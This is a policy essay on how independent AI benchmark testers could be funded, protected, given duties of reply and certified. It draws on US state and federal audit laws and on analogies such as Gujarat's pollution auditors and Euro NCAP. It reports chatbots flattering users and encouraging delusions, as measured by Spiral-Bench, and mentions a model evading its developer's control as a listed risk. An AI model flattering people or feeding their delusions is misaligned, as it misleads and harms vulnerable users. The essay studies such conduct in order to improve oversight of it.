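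Public computing programmes don't remove the cost of testing closed models. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, offers researchers and teachers computing time. They can use it to run downloadable models, including the simulated users and judges in a test like Spiral-Bench. But a closed model runs on its developer's computers, so a team with free access to a supercomputer still has to buy tokens to test it.

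In 2025 the UK announced a fund for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for the organisations that use them, and Singapore ran a pilot that paired testing firms with companies using generative AI. A small testing firm can benefit from such schemes if it has clients. Paech tests chatbots on his own initiative, so a grant for public-interest research would suit him better. The UK's AI Security Institute has set a precedent as one of METR's funders.

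#### Benchmarks as a public good

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic reason for public funding. A good benchmark helps customers, journalists and governments, most of whom pay the tester nothing. In their model, society should keep investing in a benchmark until another dollar no longer produces a dollar of public value. A private producer stops sooner because it receives only a share α of that value:

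- best for society: V′(B) × dB/dI = C′(I)
- best for the producer: α × V′(B) × dB/dI = C′(I)

Here, I is investment, B is the benchmark's validity, V is its value to society, and C is the cost. The left side is what a little more investment adds, and the right side is what it costs.

The gap can be very large. If a benchmark's value rises with the square root of the money spent on it, a producer who receives a fifth of the value has reason to spend only 0.2², or 4%, of the ideal amount. The gap would be smaller if costs rose more steeply, and α would be hard to measure. The model also assumes that producers care only about what they earn, whereas people like Paech work partly out of interest or concern. That makes small teams a bargain for the public, but it also means a benchmark can disappear when one person loses interest.

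Esposito and Zhang add that replacing old questions becomes more expensive as models improve. A question is most useful for measuring the leading models when its difficulty is close to their ability, and fewer and fewer people can write questions that hard. This affects tests of mathematics and science more than tests of flattery. A flattery test might use messages from a user who believes he has found a secret code in the newspaper, which can be written without advanced mathematical skill. Small teams can therefore probably afford to keep measuring behaviour after they have given up on measuring advanced skills.

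The main objection to public money is that officials will fund tests of whatever currently worries the government. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 the US refocused CAISI on national security, including possible back doors in rivals' AI systems. Officials running a CAISI grant programme would have reason to favour tests of Chinese models over tests of how American chatbots respond to lonely people. Private donors also have preferences about which tests to fund.

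A government could limit this influence by letting an independent panel choose projects and by funding upkeep as well as new ideas. It could also award some money afterwards to tests that other researchers had repeated and found useful. Testers could then choose a subject without an official's prior approval, but they would have to cover their own costs first. Esposito and Zhang also favour independent governance, with a protected supply of fresh questions and public rules for making and scoring them.

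### Running a secret test on a secret model

Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where a tester wants to keep questions private and a developer wants to keep a model private. The tester needs to run the model and may need to know exactly which version it is. The developer may want to inspect the questions or the scoring, especially after a bad result. Ordinary API testing keeps the model private but not the questions.

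A trusted host could sit between the two:

1. The developer sends the host an encrypted copy of the model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions and scoring software.
2. The host's computer decrypts both inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the hardware that even the computer's owner can't read.
3. The hardware produces a signed record of which software ran, so that both sides can check that nobody changed it.
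4. Only the score and any results that both sides have agreed to release leave the enclave.

The arrangement has several weaknesses. A developer could submit a better-behaved model than the one it sells, so the tester should later buy ordinary access and compare the replies to a few unimportant prompts. Scoring mistakes would also be harder to find if nobody could read the answers. Both sides could let the host release a random sample of answers, but those questions would then have to be retired. The technology also isn't ready for routine use. Charnock and colleagues write that it probably needs to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

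CAISI, a government body, tried half of this arrangement when it tested DeepSeek V4 on the ARC Prize Foundation's unpublished puzzles. The other half was unnecessary because DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to download. OpenAI's o3 model was closed, so in 2024 the foundation had to compromise by using a "semi-private" set of puzzles and keeping its most secret set off OpenAI's servers. Bucknall and colleagues attribute that precaution to the risk of exposure.

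A government institute would be a natural host, since it already handles secrets and some developers already give it models before release. Until that is practical, developers could promise in writing not to store a tester's questions or train on them. Outsiders couldn't verify such a promise, but it would take almost no effort to make, and breaking it would expose the developer to a lawsuit.

### A duty to answer

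Even a well-funded team with full access can report a serious fault and get no reply. The Belfer Center researchers found no specific, public response to most of the significant risks outsiders had reported. A law could require developers to reply publicly within a set time, saying whether they accept the finding and what they will do about it.

Recent proposals focus on reporting risks to the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more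 than 50 people. That may be a sensible threshold for taking a product off the market, but it is far too high for requiring a letter. Spiral-Bench's findings wouldn't qualify however many users a chatbot had harmed, because delusions aren't among the listed causes.

A better threshold for a reply would be credible evidence that a model breaks a safety rule its developer has published, or that it could seriously injure somebody. The tester would send the company and a regulator the transcripts, settings, date and model version. If the regulator accepted the report, the company might have 30 days to reply in public, and the tester could then rerun the test to check any promised repair. Findings about weapons would need a confidential reply, with a short public notice that left out the dangerous details.

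The regulator would have to reject many bad reports, especially now that AI can write convincing ones in minutes. The simplest filter is to have someone else repeat the test. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 50 describe real faults. If a repeat confirms 80% of the real faults and 5% of the false ones, 40 real and about 48 false reports get through, so companies would still spend most of their work on false reports. Requiring two successful repeats leaves 32 real reports and two or three false ones. It also rejects 18 real reports, so testers should be able to resubmit with better evidence.

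This calculation assumes that the repeats make unrelated mistakes. If everyone uses the same judge model, and it misgrades answers in one company's style, a second run will repeat the error. At least one repeat should therefore use human graders or a different judge. The regulator should also pay for the repeats, because a hobbyist who has spent the year's budget finding a fault can't afford two more runs. For tests made of short conversations, the API bill would be small compared with the salary of the official who reads the report.

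Developers could fairly object that replying takes staff away from fixing problems, but the burden looks light on past figures. The adverse findings in the Belfer Center study averaged roughly five a month across all developers, though a legal duty would attract many more reports. A harder problem is that companies could answer every report with the same polite paragraph. The regulator would need the power to reject replies that don't address the evidence and to fine companies that keep sending them.

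## Should benchmarks or testers be certified, and how?

A regulator that has to act on outsiders' findings could save itself some checking by approving certain tests or testers in advance. Several American states have taken steps towards this, but their laws mostly suit firms that audit a company's internal procedures, rather than one-person benchmarks. The best evidence, from pollution auditors in India, suggests that approving inspectors does little good if the company being inspected still chooses and pays them. For small teams, a cheap public register with random rechecks looks better than a licence.

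### What a certificate could cover

A certifier could vouch for a benchmark, the tester who runs it, or a single score. These are separate jobs because a competent tester can run a bad benchmark, and a company can misreport its score on a good one.

Criteria for benchmarks already exist. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement, and scores 24 benchmarks against them. Most of the 24 didn't report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most weren't easy to replicate. One person could meet many of the criteria with a few days of writing, for example by explaining what the test measures and publishing the code.

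But a checklist like this covers how the makers built and documented a test, and a well-documented test can still have wrong answers. Software engineers checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but OpenAI abandoned the test less than two years later because of faulty tasks and leaked answers. A certificate from 2024 would have made the test look trustworthy after it no longer was, so a benchmark's certificate needs an early expiry date.

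ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water. An accreditation body sends assessors to check the laboratory's staff, equipment, records and impartiality. The laboratory must also show that its methods work and state how uncertain its measurements are. Accreditation covers only the tests on an agreed list, so approval for lead doesn't extend to pesticides. Many laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their results.

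Proficiency tests would suit AI well. An organiser could train a known fault into a model, give it to ten teams under a made-up name, and see which of them found the fault. A hobbyist might easily do better than a consulting firm. The rest of the standard is harder to transfer, because a water laboratory can check its instruments against a sample with a known amount of lead, but no such reference sample exists for flattery. Kirgis and colleagues found that even people grade flattery inconsistently. Accreditation could show that a team applies its method consistently, but not that the method measures the right thing.

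The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which computer companies founded in 1988, certifies individual results. Its members had been advertising database speeds that customers couldn't compare. A company that wants to publish a TPC score runs the test itself, and a TPC-approved auditor checks that the run followed the rules. The company must disclose the full configuration and its price, and rivals have 60 days to challenge the result. The system must also go on sale within about six months. A similar rule for AI would have caught Meta's switch with Llama 4 Maverick.

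The TPC has also dealt with products built for the test. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database purely to raise its benchmark score. Oracle defended the feature, but the council later banned what it called "benchmark specials".

Certifying an AI score could be much simpler than a TPC audit. The certificate would list the exact model version, date, interface, settings and number of attempts, and somebody who hadn't run the test would check a random sample of the grades. If 5% of the grades are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Checking 60 short answers would take an afternoon. Paech could have done this check for Grok 4.1 before xAI announced its EQ-Bench score. The check wouldn't reveal how many other versions xAI had tried. For that, a developer would have to register its runs before seeing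 the scores.

#### Stars for cars

Euro NCAP, which rates the crash safety of new cars in Europe, runs the tests itself and gives each car up to five stars. A carmaker needs legal approval to sell a car but doesn't need any stars. Euro NCAP's members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. When it published its first results in 1997, carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months.

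Euro NCAP also keeps raising its requirements. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although it was basically the same car. Ratings that carry a date and get harder to earn are a good way to deal with benchmarks that models have mastered. But a car doesn't change after the crash test, whereas OpenAI seems to have changed ChatGPT-5 substantially within two months. Euro NCAP also needs far more money than a small team has, so small teams could more plausibly invent tests for such an organisation to adopt, as CAISI adopted the ARC Prize's puzzles.

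### What the new laws require

The new American laws cover testers and companies, but none certifies a benchmark. Several use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an outside body that a public authority recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", although most of the dates in the laws fall after 2027.

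| Law | What it does | Main date | Could a small benchmark team take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate IVOs, which nobody has to hire | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Perhaps |
| California AB 1405 | Makes auditors register before doing certain AI audits | 1 January 2029 | Yes, but it may have no reason to |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Tries out up to five IVOs | Takes effect 1 October 2027 | Perhaps, with a narrow specialism |
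| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large developers to have a yearly audit | 1 January 2028 | As a contractor to the auditor |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would require yearly audits, plus licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Not passed | As a subcontractor |

#### California

California doesn't bar a lone tester from becoming an IVO. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an AI auditor can be "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation". Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the state's Government Operations Agency must consider their expertise and independence.

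An IVO must be an AI auditor, which the law defines as someone who audits on behalf of a third party. These audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Paech has no client and sees no internal controls, which makes it hard to qualify. However, a later clause says an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register, which may give the agency room to admit benchmark teams. An earlier version would have suited them better because it also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as an audit, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813* analysis.

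The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors pay a yearly fee and can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. If "covered audit" means the same as in SB 813, a public leaderboard needs no registration, which is good because a hobbyist shouldn't need the state's permission to publish a score.

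#### Connecticut

The subject matter of Connecticut's pilot is the best fit for a team like Paech's. The pilot covers personal injury and "other harms", and applicants propose which risks they will check. An IVO could therefore specialise in chatbots that feed delusions.

It would need much more than a leaderboard, though. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires each applicant to define an acceptable level of risk, set measurable targets and explain how it will keep monitoring the models it has verified. Spiral-Bench ranks chatbots but has no established pass mark. To apply, Paech would have to decide how often a chatbot may encourage a delusion and still pass, and defend that number to the state. The state can also revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm in question and the case exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods, so a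 person working alone might reasonably decline the responsibility.

The pilot ends in March 2031, but the state has to evaluate it by the end of 2028, about 15 months after the law takes effect. By then, the IVOs may have verified very few models.

#### Illinois

Illinois is the only one of these states that requires developers to be audited. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

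The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, but it must follow accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore win the work and hire a benchmark specialist for the technical part. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the law sets no qualifications for those third parties. A small team with a good test of hacking ability could do these assessments, but a test of flattery would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

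#### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two committees that day. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the bill's two tiers. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuous assessment. An IVO could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for all of it. The bill, which is aimed partly at the Illinois law,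 would also stop states from imposing their own duties in this area.

One provision of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would give IVOs a selfish reason to report problems in writing instead of going easy on their clients. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

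#### The White House deadlines

The earliest deadlines are voluntary commitments under an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

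A few weeks is also too short for a two-person team to arrange the contracts, insurance and secure computers that such work needs. The auditors are more likely to be large firms or evaluators that already work inside the companies.

A small benchmark team may not want any of these roles. A designation could bring the team paid work and make officials take its findings more seriously. But auditors normally sign confidentiality agreements and examine only what the engagement covers, while Paech can test any chatbot on sale and publish the worst transcripts the same day.

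### Who chooses the tester, and who pays

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, already had approved outside auditors when economists went to see how well they worked. Factories in polluting industries had to hire one every year and send the readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 of these factories and placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

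- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported breach was real, the auditors had missed about 88% of the offenders (52 of every 59). A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

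The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories that could no longer choose their auditor also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and became more truthful only at the factories under the new ones, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution accurately. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

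The new California and Illinois laws and the federal bill all forbid payments that depend on the auditor's findings, but they let the company choose and pay the auditor. A factory in Gujarat didn't need to offer a bonus for a clean report because it could hire a different auditor the next year, and an AI company could do the same.

The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. It changed several rules at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Smoke is also easier to audit than an AI model, because particles have a legal limit and two engineers can measure the same chimney. An AI evaluator's reputation may matter more than a smoke auditor's, because journalists read its reports. But Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of possible clients, while an evaluator of frontier models has perhaps six and can't easily afford to lose one.

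Repeat checks are where public benchmarks have an advantage over most other kinds of evaluation. Suppose a tester gains g in future business by going easy on a client, somebody rechecks a share q of all tests, and a tester who gets caught loses L. Going easy then pays only if

g > q × L.

If one test in ten is rechecked, the penalty for cheating has to be ten times the gain to deter it. Anyone with an account can recheck a public benchmark, so the chance of a recheck can be high and the penalty can be low. But almost nobody can recheck METR's review of Anthropic's research speed, because it relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

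#### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have also proposed rules for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, on 18 September 2026, after several developers had called for outsiders to work inside AI companies. Under the letter's conditions for independence, no AI company may own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest. Companies may redact sensitive details, but only for specific reasons and within a time limit.

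The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, protection from retaliation, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and the same access as a highly privileged employee. It recommends a written standard called AEF-1 as one way to make such terms enforceable.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, which helps businesses adopt Claude. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition about other significant business. Some signatories might also struggle to meet it, because the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, who signed in a personal capacity, run companies that sell testing services. A hobbyist who pays for an ordinary account meets nearly all the conditions for independence but none of the conditions for access.

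#### A common fund

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would take both the choice of tester and the payment out of companies' hands. Their system would work like this:

1. A designation body decides which testers qualify, and for what kind of work.
2. AI companies pay a compulsory fee into a common fund.
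3. A fund administrator, with its own governance, invites qualified testers to submit plans. It checks their expertise and security before comparing prices.
4. The company can object if the chosen tester has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays the tester for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

A tester could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original tester could veto.

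The proposal is unusually favourable to small teams. An IVO could be a single consultant, and a small one could submit detailed protocols and a declaration of interests instead of employing compliance staff. Testers would qualify for a speciality, such as AI tutors in classrooms, and could join a consortium for bigger jobs. The fund would give grants to newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine everyday harms as well as catastrophes, which would cover most of what small teams measure.

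The system's weakness is that it needs so many organisations. Besides the designation body and the fund, it needs others to certify individual evaluators, validate methods and settle disputes, and many of these don't exist yet. The researchers work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from a compulsory fund. The administrator would choose testers by competition or rotation, which leaves more room for favouritism than Gujarat's lottery. Drawing at random from qualified applicants would be cheaper and harder to manipulate.

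### Objections to certification

Cost is the most obvious problem for small teams. California's Government Operations Agency expected a 2025 version of AB 1405 to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 200 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. The lower figure is about 12 times what the AI4Math team spent in cash on its benchmark. California could charge small testers less, but then larger firms or taxpayers would make up the difference. AB 1405 also excuses licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. This is partly reasonable, since accountants already answer to their own board, but it makes entry easier for an accounting firm than for an AI specialist.

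Approved methods could also fall behind the models. Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading labs release a new model about every two months, so a test that took a year to approve would be about six models behind. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an IVO's licence when its methods become obsolete, but only after the obsolete methods had done harm. Approving a team's procedure for replacing questions and checking answers would be better, with the team free to change the questions without further approval.

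*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more ambitious system, in which every finding would have conditions attached and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Audits would come in four levels of assurance, from roughly the best of current practice up to a level where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. Periodic deep audits would run alongside automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, such as how a model behaves through its API. A small team could do that monitoring well without inside access to the company, by running the same 30 conversations every week and reporting when the results changed.

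Developers might also capture the process. SB 813 requires California's working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, and rivals have a reason to watch each other. IBM has reason to complain if Oracle cheats, for example, which is partly why the TPC works even though computer companies run it. But rivalry doesn't protect the process when all the companies want the same thing. No developer gains much from a rigorous public test of how often chatbots flatter lonely customers, so a committee of developers could quietly leave it out.

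An official certificate can also make a weak test look strong. In Connecticut, a company sued privately over an injury can show the court that an IVO verified its model. The law sensibly limits this evidence to the risk the IVO checked, and it doesn't let companies use it against the state or if they were reckless. Even so, a jury might give a certificate more weight than the test deserves. For example, a certificate for "no harmful advice" based on Spiral-Bench's method would mean very little, because human graders hardly agreed on what counted.

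The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405. Its representative said a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, but it is right that nobody has settled what a good AI audit looks like.

### Licence, register or nothing

Governments could require testers to hold a full license, keep a light public register of them, or leave them unregulated. In the table, openness means how easily a newcomer can start testing and publishing.

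| Option | Cost to a small team | Openness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licensing | High, because of fees, security rules and inspections | Low | Good for competence, but methods may date and few rivals remain to find mistakes |
| Light register with disclosure rules | A few days of paperwork a year | High | Depends on whether anyone checks the disclosures and repeats the tests |
| No certification | None | Complete | Varies widely, and readers have to judge each test themselves |

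Full licensing makes sense when a tester sees company secrets or its findings have legal force. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an IVO's warning could lead the government to suspend a model. Somebody should check that the people who issue such warnings are competent and can keep company secrets secure. The same requirements would be excessive for a public leaderboard. An American law that required a licence to publish test scores would probably also conflict with the First Amendment.

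Testing without certification has worked surprisingly well. Outsiders needed no one's approval to find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam or the advantage built into Llama 4's rating. But they tend to check famous benchmarks, and a journalist who comes across an obscure one can't quickly find out who paid for it.

A voluntary register would fill that gap cheaply. Each team would disclose its funding, free credits, job talks with developers, and whether any developer had access to the questions. It would publish the model version, date and settings with every score, and say who had checked the grading. The register's operator would pick some results at random and pay another team to repeat them. Rerunning 100 agent tasks for each of 50 results a year would cost about $80,000 to $160,000 at Vals AI's rates, before salaries, which is a small fraction of California's estimate for its auditor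 register. The operator would remove any team that refused a recheck or hid a sponsor, though that team could still publish.

The operator should call these teams "registered" and never "certified", because it would be vouching only for their openness. Some readers would miss the difference. Still, the disclosure rule would have been useful for FrontierMath. Epoch AI would have had to negotiate the right to disclose OpenAI's role or leave its best-known benchmark off the register, and readers would have learned something either way.
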